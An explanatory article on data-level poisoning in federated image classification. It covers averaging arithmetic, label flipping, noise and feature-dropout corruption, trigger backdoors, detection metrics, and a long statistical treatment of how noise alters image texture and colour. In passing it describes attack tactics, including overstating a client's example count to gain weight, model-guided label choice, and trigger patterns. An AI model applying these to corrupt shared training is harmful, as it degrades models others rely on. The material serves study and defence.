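# Data-level poisoning in federated learning: noisy and incomplete training images, and how they differ from tampered model updates

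## How does federated learning work, and where can a malicious client interfere?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without collecting either. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk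 prediction.

Federated learning protects privacy by keeping training data on the clients, so the server cannot inspect that data. Anyone who controls a client can exploit this to corrupt training deliberately, which researchers call "poisoning". McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they did not address, and many papers have since examined this problem.

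### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. The network that McMahan and colleagues trained on small colour photographs had about a million. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a score for how wrong the model's predictions are. In federated learning this happens in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
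2. Each client trains on its own examples. It takes a small batch, works out which change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch (the gradient gives the direction), makes a small step that way, and moves on to the next batch. A client with 600 images, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 such steps.
3. The client subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended with. The difference, $\Delta_k$ for client $k$, is its model update, and the client sends it to the server. (Some systems send the final parameters instead. The server knows the starting point, so this comes to the same thing.)
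4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts the next round.

Every round begins with the server sending out one common model, because whether averaging works can depend on the parameters the networks started from. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but when the two had started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model.

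The averaging rule, federated averaging, gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. Take three clients and follow a single parameter, which currently stands at 2.00:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
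|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.01 |

The contributions add up to +0.13, so the parameter moves to 2.13. If C has corrupted its data, and training on them yields an update of −0.50 instead of +0.10, C's contribution becomes −0.05, the sum becomes +0.07, and the parameter moves to 2.07. C's update changed by 0.60, but the parameter changed by only 0.06 because C's weight is a tenth.

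That protection is thinner than it looks. The weight scales C's influence, but it puts a ceiling on it only if something also limits the size of C's update. If C could write any number it liked, it could send −21.2 and set the parameter to exactly zero. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: no rule that combines the clients' vectors linearly, as averaging does, can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a participant that may behave in any way whatever.)

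The server usually trusts the example count $n_k$ that each client reports, so a client can increase its weight by overstating it. If C claims 3,000 examples when it has 100, its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.77, and the same update of −0.50 lowers the parameter to about 1.65. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) describes a server that instead estimates each client's data volume from its gradients. A cruder remedy is to give all clients equal weight, as some experiments do, but small clients then have more influence than their share of the data would give them.

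### The two points of interference

A malicious client can interfere before, during or after local training. Before training, it can corrupt its data by adding noise to the images, blanking out parts of them, or changing the labels. It then trains exactly as an honest client would. During training, it can alter the learning rate or the loss function. After training, it can tamper with the update and send numbers that no training run produced. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes changes to the learning rate or loss function as update tampering. They are not data-level poisoning in the sense used here, because data-level poisoning leaves the training procedure unchanged.

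Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with model updates has to break into the device and take over the software that runs there. Poisoning the data requires less access, because the attacker only has to get bad pictures into a phone's photo library.

At the first point, the server receives neither the images nor their labels, so it cannot look for noisy pictures or count blank pixels. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* that data inspection, the natural defence in ordinary machine learning, is unavailable. They list only a few things that the server knows in a standard system, namely the shared model after each round, the models or gradients that clients send, the clients' identities, which labels each client holds, and sometimes the size of each client's dataset.

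At the second point, the server in some systems sees the full update and knows who sent it. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a server can inspect individual updates only where there is no secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal the combined update but hide the separate ones. With secure aggregation, the server in the example above would learn that the sum was +0.07 but could not tell that C had pulled it down.

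The server receives a list of parameter changes whether a client trained on corrupted data or tampered with its update. In the corrupted-data case, those changes come from normal training on bad examples.

### What attackers want, and how many there are

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything. A targeted attack aims to make it misclassify particular inputs or classes, such as one kind of road sign as another, and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact to avoid detection. Researchers measure untargeted attacks by the drop in accuracy on clean test images. For targeted attacks, they usually also report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

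Random noise and blanked-out features are untargeted by nature, while wrong labels can be used in targeted or untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat data poisoning as mostly targeted and use the targeted version of their label attacks. Untargeted attacks can do harm that is hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the case of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without interference but reaches 78 to 82% under attack. Its operator has no unattacked copy for comparison and may well assume the lower figure is the best the data allow.

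How much damage an attack does depends heavily on the fraction of clients that are malicious. Published experiments use high fractions. Zhang and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients out of 50. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used 3 out of 15 and 20 out of 100. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) ranged from 2 to 8 corrupt clients out of 10.

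Shejwalkar and colleagues think such figures are unrealistic for systems that run on consumer devices. Gboard has around a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for update tampering. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which operates such a system, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. It does not apply to small federations. If ten hospitals train a model together and one has bad data, that is already 10% of clients.

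The share of clients that are malicious is easy to confuse with the share of a malicious client's own examples that are corrupt. Scott and colleagues varied the second share from 20% to 60%. If four in ten clients are malicious, all clients hold equal amounts of data, and 40% of each malicious client's examples are corrupt, then only 16% of all training examples are corrupt.

### Uneven data among honest clients

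Malicious clients are difficult to detect by looking for unusual updates, because honest clients can also send unusual updates when their data differ, as when one person photographs dogs and another photographs food. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn at random from the same overall pool, and non-IID when clients draw from different distributions, which is the normal case in practice.

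To study this, experimenters split a standard dataset unevenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of digits by label and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. The usual method today draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A smaller value of a single parameter, $\alpha$, makes the split more uneven. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* that each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and all clients have the same mix as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

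Uneven data across clients can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attacker. On a ten-class image task, Hsu and colleagues found that plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for ordinary centralised training. Changing how the server applied the updates raised accuracy to 76.9%.

Values of $\alpha$ are not always directly comparable across papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes 0.5 as severe unevenness, Zhang and colleagues use 0.5 as their only non-IID setting, and Scott and colleagues use 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The definition of $\alpha$ also varies. Hsu and colleagues multiply it by each class's overall proportion, while *Rethinking LoRA* applies it to every class directly. With ten equal classes, each proportion is 0.1, so an $\alpha$ of 5 in Hsu and colleagues' convention is equivalent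 to 0.5 in *Rethinking LoRA*.

Simulating clients by dealing out classes unevenly varies what their pictures show, but not how the pictures look. Real clients also differ in cameras, lighting and image quality, and both Zhang and colleagues and Raj and colleagues say that research has neglected these differences. This is a serious omission for detecting noisy images, since a noise detector may flag an honest client with a cheap camera.

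### The image datasets

Nearly all the experiments use a few small public datasets. A computer stores a grayscale image as one grid of brightness values, called a channel. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue.

| Dataset | Content | Channels | Pixels | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 1 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
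| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 3 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 3 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 3 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |

The upper two rows differ from the rest in more than colour. A white digit on a plain black background is far simpler than a photograph of a frog. Experimenters also often change the network along with the data. For example, Zhang and colleagues train LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST and the much deeper ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Any of these differences could cause a gap between results on the two datasets.

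### Measuring detection

A detector gives each client a suspicion score. Suppose a federation has ten clients. The two malicious ones score 0.9 and 0.6, and the eight honest ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

Detection AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs to compare. The client at 0.9 wins all eight of its pairs, and the client at 0.6 wins seven and loses to the honest client at 0.7. The AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. Scott and colleagues write the definition as

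$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in Q}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of corrupt items, $Q$ the set of clean ones, $s$ the score, and the bracket counts 1 for a win and ½ for a tie. A value of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance. Below 0.5 it ranks the honest clients as the more suspicious ones.

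AUC describes how the detector ranks clients, but a server must choose a cut-off to exclude any of them. Recall is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags at that cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags by mistake. With a cut-off of 0.8, the detector in the example flags one of the two malicious clients and no honest ones, so recall is 50% and the false positive rate is zero. Lowering the cut-off to 0.55 flags both malicious clients but also one in eight honest clients, which raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 12.5%.

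Some papers report plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which can make a detector look better than it is. In a federation with 3 malicious clients out of 15, a detector that never flags any client is 80% accurate.

Scott and colleagues compute the AUC not only between clients but also within a single corrupt client, comparing its corrupted examples with its clean ones. The within-client comparison is useful because a corrupt client may stand out from other clients merely for having an unusual mix of classes. As a check, they also ran the same federations without corruption and computed the AUC for the clients that would have been corrupted. Any departure from 0.5 in those runs reflects differences already present in the data.

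## What kinds of data-level poisoning are there?

A training example for an image classifier consists of an image, $x$, and a label, $y$, that names what the image shows. A malicious client can corrupt the image, the label or both, or replace the pair entirely. It can make the change at random, by a simple rule, or with knowledge of the model. It can try to make the model worse overall or to cause one particular mistake. The table sorts the common corruptions by what the client changes, how it chooses the change, and what it aims to achieve.

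| Corruption | What the client does | Example | Part changed | Choice of change | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random number from a bell curve to every pixel value | A grainy dog photo, still labelled "dog" | Image | Random | General damage |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Overwrites random pixels with pure black or white | A dog photo covered in specks | Image | Random | General damage |
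| Random feature dropout | Sets random pixel values to zero | A dog photo with 30% of its values missing | Image | Random | General damage |
| Colour change | Shifts or mixes the red, green and blue values | A dog photo with a blue tint | Image | Random or by rule | Either |
| Random label flipping | Swaps the label for a random wrong one | Dog photos labelled "frog", "ship" and "truck" | Label | Random | General damage |
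| Source-to-target label flipping | Gives all examples of one class the label of another | Every "dog" becomes "cat" | Label | By rule | One error |
| Out-of-distribution examples | Replaces examples with ones of a different sort | House numbers among animal photos | Whole example | Random or by rule | General damage |
| Trigger pattern | Adds a small mark to images and gives them one chosen label | Photos with a blue cross, all labelled "bird" | Image and label | By rule | One error |

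Researchers call the last kind a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it meets an image that carries the mark.

### Changing the image

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, write a client's corrupted dataset as

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}} = \{(x_i + \Delta x,\; y_i)\}, \qquad P(\Delta x \neq 0) = \gamma$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change to an image and $\gamma$ is the share of images that the client changes. With 600 images and $\gamma = 0.4$, the client corrupts about 240 and leaves the rest alone. The formula covers more than additive noise. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), blanking out a pixel with value 0.7 means a $\Delta x$ of −0.7 at that pixel, and turning it white means +0.3. Surveys usually illustrate corrupted images with noise or added patterns, but dropped features and colour changes fit the same description.

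Noisy images and out-of-distribution images differ in degree. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues classify images of pure random noise as out-of-distribution, and a client can produce one by adding noise to an ordinary photo until nothing of the photo remains.

### Changing the label

Label flips come in several patterns, and their effect depends on the pattern. Scott and colleagues give each selected image a random wrong label and keep it throughout training. They point out that the true class can still be the most common label after such flips. Suppose a client flips 60% of its dog labels in a ten-class dataset. If the flips are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class receives under 7% of the dog images, while 40% are still labelled "dog". If the client instead relabels the same 60% as "cat", more dog images are labelled "cat" than "dog".

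Other experiments change labels by fixed rules. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), malicious clients replace label number $c$ with $C - c - 1$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) includes an attack that relabels several source classes as a single target class.

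### Using knowledge of the model

An attacker can apply any of these rules without knowing anything about the model. More elaborate attacks require some knowledge of it, and federated learning makes them easier because every client receives the current model.

An attacker can use that model to choose which wrong label to apply. Raj and colleagues describe a method that runs images through the model, averages the internal representation of each class, and relabels the victim class as the class with the nearest average. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant for non-IID data, where one client's images are a poor guide to the classes overall. The attacker tries each wrong label on its images of the victim class and keeps the one that produces the smallest gradient, because learning that label changes the model least.

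Attackers can choose image changes in the same way. Xie and colleagues describe the AT²FT attack, which leaves all labels correct and searches for the changes to some of the client's images that most increase the model's loss on clean data. Random noise of the same size would almost never produce those changes. Attackers can also use generative models to create poisoned examples from scratch.

*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) used computer-network data to compare label flipping with "feature poisoning", which alters the inputs. A later version of the study (Nowroozi, 2025) reports that the server easily detected label flipping, while feature poisoning succeeded without a significant drop in accuracy. Network records have little in common with photographs, so these results are not direct evidence about poisoned images.

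### The 2020 label-flipping study

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference for label flipping in federated learning. In its attack, malicious clients relabel every example of a source class as a target class, change nothing else, and then train normally.

Tolpegin and colleagues divided the data randomly and equally among 50 clients, so the data were IID. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. They varied the share of malicious clients from 2% to 50% and averaged most results over ten runs. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and one with two on Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset they tested three label flips, chosen by how often an unpoisoned model confused the two classes. The unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model mistook 200 test dogs for cats, but only 16 airplanes for birds.

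Their main measure was class recall, the share of a class's test images that the model recognises. (A detector's recall is the share of malicious clients it catches.) The table shows how many percentage points of recall the source class lost.

| Malicious clients | Dog → cat (CIFAR-10) | Trouser → dress (Fashion-MNIST) | Shirt → T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
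| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most about seven points, and the model offset some of that loss by recognising more cats. In a comparison of all classes, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs, rose by 3.0 for cats, and changed by 0.17 for the other eight classes together. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure on dogs.

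The study is often cited as proof that a handful of malicious clients is enough to do damage. Xie and colleagues, for instance, repeat the finding that 4% of clients cut the victim class's recall by 10 points on Fashion-MNIST. That figure is for the coat-to-shirt flip, the most damaging of the three at that level, and the loss in the study's own table is 7.2 points. The other two Fashion-MNIST flips lowered recall by about 2 points or less.

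Flipping labels between classes that the model already confuses can do less damage than flipping labels between less similar classes. Tolpegin and colleagues found that flipping airplanes to birds did more damage than flipping dogs to cats in four of six CIFAR-10 scenarios. At the highest levels of poisoning, this is partly a ceiling effect, because recall for dogs started at 69.2% and could fall by no more than 69.2 percentage points. Still, the result fits poorly with attacks that look for the nearest class, and it suggests that an attacker cannot simply pick the most similar pair.

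Late poisoning did more lasting harm than early poisoning because training stopped before the model could recover. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as an unpoisoned one. When at least one malicious client took part in the last round, final recall of the source class averaged 12.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when none did.

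Tolpegin and colleagues also concluded that CIFAR-10 was the more vulnerable dataset. With 30% malicious clients, recall fell to 19.7% for dogs in CIFAR-10 but only to 58.2% for coats in the grayscale dataset. Colour may not be the reason, because the networks and classes differed too. Even the ranking depends on which pair of classes is flipped. At the same 30%, flipping trousers to dresses in grayscale lowered recall by 40.3 points, while flipping automobiles to trucks in colour lowered it by 36.3 points.

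Later evidence is less alarming. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which averaging diluted the effect of wrong labels and the attack largely failed. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested an attack in which malicious clients relabelled 888 of the 1,381 "circle" training images (64%) as "donut". After 50 rounds, the model classified only 12.6% of circle test images as donuts, although that share was still rising. In the 2020 study by Tolpegin and colleagues, relabelling about 40% of dog images left the model unable to recognise dogs. The later experiment fine-tuned a model instead of training one from the start, which may explain some of the gap. It also ran for a quarter as many rounds.

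### Where the surveys disagree

Xie and colleagues classify attacks by where they start and what they target. "Data to model" attacks tamper with data alone to harm the model, and label flipping is their standard example. "Model to model" attacks tamper with updates. "Model to data" attacks try to recover private data from updates, which is a privacy problem, not poisoning. Composite attacks tamper with both data and updates.

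The first two classes roughly correspond to data-level poisoning and model-update attacks. Xie and colleagues count a client that overstates its number of examples as a "data to model" attacker, even though its images and labels are all genuine. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction less clear by defining data poisoning to include altering the model parameters a client sends.

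Sources disagree most about how to classify backdoors. Hallaji and colleagues treat them as data poisoning, Raj and colleagues list them separately from poisoning, and Xie and colleagues use them as the main example of a composite attack. These classifications differ because they reflect different attackers. A client that adds blue crosses to its photos, relabels them and trains normally has poisoned only its data. Many backdoor attackers also tamper with their model updates, enlarging them so that the backdoor survives averaging. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues and *Federated Learning* (Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh, 2024) use "backdoor" for targeted attacks in general, which would include the dog-to-cat flip even though it has no trigger.

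Papers also use the word "targeted" inconsistently. Tolpegin and colleagues use it to mean errors in particular classes. Hallaji and colleagues also apply it to noise that an attacker adds only to images of one class, without choosing which wrong answer the model should give. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* describes its rule for changing labels as targeted, although with ten classes the rule changes every label in the dataset.

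Attacks can also be divided into "dirty-label" attacks, which change labels, and "clean-label" attacks, which do not. Noisy images with correct labels seem to be clean-label, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify random changes to the data that way. Raj and colleagues, however, reserve the term for changes too subtle to see, which rules out heavy noise. *GShield* (2025) classifies clean-label attacks, with added noise as the example, as label flipping, even though they change no labels. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also say that dirty-label attacks are generally easier to detect because image and label visibly disagree, but a federated server cannot look at the examples to see this.

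All these schemes assume an attacker. Gupta and colleagues add "unreliable" clients, honest participants with blurred or low-resolution images, whose updates can look malicious. Their server is meant to distinguish the two, excluding attackers but keeping unreliable clients at a reduced weight, because a client with a poor camera may hold the only pictures of a rare class. A noisy image alone doesn't show whether someone added the noise on purpose.

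### "Noise" and "dropout" have other meanings

In this literature, "additive noise" usually means parameter noise, which is added to a model's weights, gradients or updates rather than to training images. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, define an "additive noise attack" as Gaussian noise that malicious clients add to their model updates. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the term for noise on the model's weights, and Gupta and colleagues use it for noise on gradients. Li and colleagues ran their attack on MNIST, which could be mistaken for a test on noisy digits, but all the images were clean. Detection rates from such experiments do not carry over to noisy images.

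Defenders also add noise. Under differential privacy, a method for hiding any one person's contribution, systems add random noise to what they release. The server in *FedNIA* feeds random noise into the clients' models and looks for unusual internal responses. A "noisy client" often has sharp pictures but wrong labels. Scott and colleagues cite two methods for detecting "extremely noisy" clients, and the methods' developers use that term for clients with around 90% or more of their labels wrong. Some papers do use "noise" in the plain sense. *A Robust Federated Learning against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Ovi and Gangopadhyay, lists noise on training examples alongside swapped labels and out-of-distribution examples.

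"Dropout" usually refers to a training technique that switches off random internal units of a network at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Scott and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which also switches units off at prediction time. They run each image through the network 20 times and use the answers to measure the model's uncertainty. In federated learning, "dropout" can also mean clients leaving during training. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list this among the attacks, since a malicious client could withdraw at a critical moment.

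Random feature dropout, the corruption in the table, sets random pixels to zero in the training data itself. How far it differs from the training technique called dropout depends on whether the client blanks its images once or draws new gaps each time it uses them, which experimenters should report. If the client blanks 30% of the pixels once and saves the result, those values never reach the network. If it draws new gaps for each of five passes over the data, any given pixel has only a 0.2% chance of being missing all five times. Redrawing the gaps is nearly the same as applying ordinary dropout to the network's input layer, which engineers sometimes do to improve a model. Noise can also be fixed once or redrawn. Scott and colleagues corrupted the same images in every round but drew new Gaussian noise for them each time.

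## What do noise and dropped features do to the texture and colour of an image?

In an ordinary photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same brightness. Additive noise and random feature dropout change each pixel independently of its neighbours, so both reduce this similarity. They can also change how a pixel's red, green and blue values relate to each other. Simple algebra gives the size of both effects. Numbers below without a named source are calculated this way, not measured on real images.

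### Neighbouring pixels in a clean image

Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, explains the regularity with a bet. A gambler learns the brightness of one pixel in an unknown photograph and has to guess the brightness of another, knowing only where the two pixels are. The known pixel is a good guide if the other is a few pixels away, because both may well belong to the same patch of sky, but it helps little if they are far apart. Randono measured this on grayscale versions of STL10, a set of small photographs. Brightness was most closely related between adjacent pixels, and the relationship weakened with distance in much the same way in every direction.

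Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Both have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. The variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

This difference variance is a simple measure of texture, close to zero in a smooth image and large in a grainy one. Batterman and Woodward (2025) recount in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that Ruderman used nearly the same quantity in the 1990s. He modelled a photograph as a pile of overlapping cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey, so that pixels match within a shape but generally not across shapes. When he turned every pixel of his forest photographs pure black or pure white, correlation fell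 with distance in almost the same way as before. Most neighbouring pixels remain alike after that drastic change, but not after noise is added or features are dropped.

The worked example in this section is an image with mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.25 and neighbour correlation 0.95. The difference between neighbouring pixels has variance 2 × 0.0625 × 0.05 = 0.00625, so neighbours typically differ by about 0.08.

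### Additive noise

A client that adds noise replaces each value $x$ with

$$x' = x + e$$

where $e$ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, drawn afresh for every pixel. The average brightness stays at $\mu$. The variance grows to $\sigma^2 + s^2$. The covariance between neighbours, which is their correlation before division by the variance, stays at $\rho\sigma^2$, because two independent random numbers have nothing in common. The correlation therefore falls, and the difference variance rises:

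$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(x'_1 - x'_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho) + 2s^2$$

At $s = 0.3$, the level Scott and colleagues used, the correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.39 and the difference variance rises about 30-fold, from 0.00625 to 0.186. In a flat patch of mid-grey, about a quarter of neighbouring pixel pairs would differ by more than half the brightness range.

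Noise adds the same amount, $2s^2 = 0.18$, to the variance of the difference between two pixels, however far apart they are. For distant, uncorrelated pixels, this variance is already 0.125, and noise raises it to 0.305, only about 2.4 times as much. Noise therefore destroys fine texture but leaves broad shapes largely intact, which is why a person can still recognise a frog in a very grainy picture.

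Real cameras produce a different kind of noise. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (Song and Rodríguez Muñoz, 2026) fits a statistical model to pairs of clean and noisy smartphone photographs. The model allows noise to be correlated between nearby pixels and between colour channels, and its distribution to vary with brightness. If the noise at two neighbouring pixels has correlation $c$, the last term in the formula becomes $2s^2(1-c)$. With $c = 0.5$, the difference variance in the example rises 15-fold instead of 30-fold. An honest client's bad camera can therefore disturb fine texture less than artificial noise of the same strength.

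### Random feature dropout

A client that drops features multiplies each value by a random mask:

$$x' = m\,x$$

Here $m$ is 1 with probability $k$ and 0 otherwise. Dropping 30% of pixels means $k = 0.7$. The effect is easier to see with the product split in two:

$$m\,x = k\,x + (m-k)\,x$$

The term $kx$ is a dimmed copy of the image. The term $(m-k)x$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated from pixel to pixel, so it behaves like noise. Its strength is proportional to the pixel's brightness, so it is zero on a black pixel.

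The mean falls to $k\mu$ and the covariance between neighbours falls to $k^2\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the noise-like term is $k(1-k)(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(x') = k^2\sigma^2 + k(1-k)(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

$$\text{Var}(x'_1 - x'_2) = 2k^2\sigma^2(1-\rho) + 2k(1-k)(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

In the worked example, the noise-like term has a variance of 0.21 × 0.3125 = 0.066 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Dropping 30% of the pixels is therefore much like dimming the picture by 30% and adding noise almost as strong as in the previous example.

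| | Clean | Noise, $s$ = 0.3 | 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Variance | 0.063 | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Covariance of neighbours | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Correlation of neighbours | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Difference variance | 0.00625 | 0.186 | 0.134 |
| Increase in difference variance | | 30-fold | 21-fold |

The size of these increases depends heavily on how smooth the clean image is. If the clean image's correlation is 0.90 instead of 0.95, they shrink to 15-fold and 11-fold. These lower figures may be more accurate for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, where neighbouring pixels show points further apart in the scene than in a large photograph.

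Dropout damages these statistics more than the content of the picture. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes a 1987 experiment in which Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in images with 16 grey levels. A pixel with 16 possible values can hold four bits of information, but from the share of correct guesses Kersten estimated that each pixel added only about 1.4 bits to what its surroundings already provided. After 30% random dropout, over 99% of missing pixels inside the image still have at least one survivor among their four adjacent neighbours. In the example, one surviving neighbour is enough to predict the missing value to within about 0.08.

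Salt-and-pepper noise falls between the two corruptions. If a client overwrites 30% of pixels with black or white in equal numbers, the mean stays at 0.5, the neighbour correlation falls to about 0.24 and the difference variance rises 29-fold. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* that Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise are easy to notice because the noise has no statistical relation to the original data. The lack of relation holds for Gaussian noise, but not quite for salt-and-pepper noise or dropout, where the change at a pixel depends on its original brightness. The formulas above do not describe the output of their own attack, which trains a generative model on the client's images and produces vague, noisy pictures that follow the statistics of the originals more closely.

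### Colour

The hue of a pixel depends on the differences between its red, green and blue values. Take the red value $R$ and the green value $G$ at one pixel, and suppose that each has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, with a correlation of $r = 0.9$ between them. A high value is reasonable for muted photographs, because a brightly lit surface tends to be bright in all three channels. If the noise in the two channels has correlation $c$, then

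$$\text{Var}(R' - G') = 2\sigma^2(1-r) + 2s^2(1-c)$$

When the client draws a separate random number for each channel, $c = 0$ and the variance rises about 15-fold. When it adds the same random number to all three channels, $c = 1$, so the noise term vanishes and the difference between channels does not change.

For example, an orange pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding the same noise, 0.2, to every channel gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a paler orange of the same hue. Saturation, measured as the gap between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest, falls from 67% to 50%, so shared noise still changes the colour somewhat. Adding different noise to each channel (0.2, −0.1 and 0.3) gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, a pinkish red.

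A client can drop either single channel values or whole pixels at random. Dropping single values turns the orange pixel green if it loses its red value, and pinkish red if it loses its green one. When 30% of values are dropped this way, only 34% of pixels keep all three values, 63% lose one or two, and 3% lose all three. Dropping 30% of whole pixels leaves the other 70% with their original colour and turns the dropped ones black, which has no hue.

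| Corruption | Variance of $R - G$ | Relative to clean | Correlation of $R$ and $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Noise, separate for each channel | 0.193 | 15 | 0.37 |
| Noise, shared by all channels | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Dropout of single channel values | 0.137 | 11 | 0.29 |
| Dropout of whole pixels | 0.0088 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Noise does the same damage to texture within any one channel whether it is shared across channels or drawn separately for each, and the same is true of dropout. The two versions differ only in how the channels relate to each other. Code that draws noise in the shape of a whole colour image gives every channel its own values, so separate noise is the likely default, but readers cannot confirm this from a paper that reports only "Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3".

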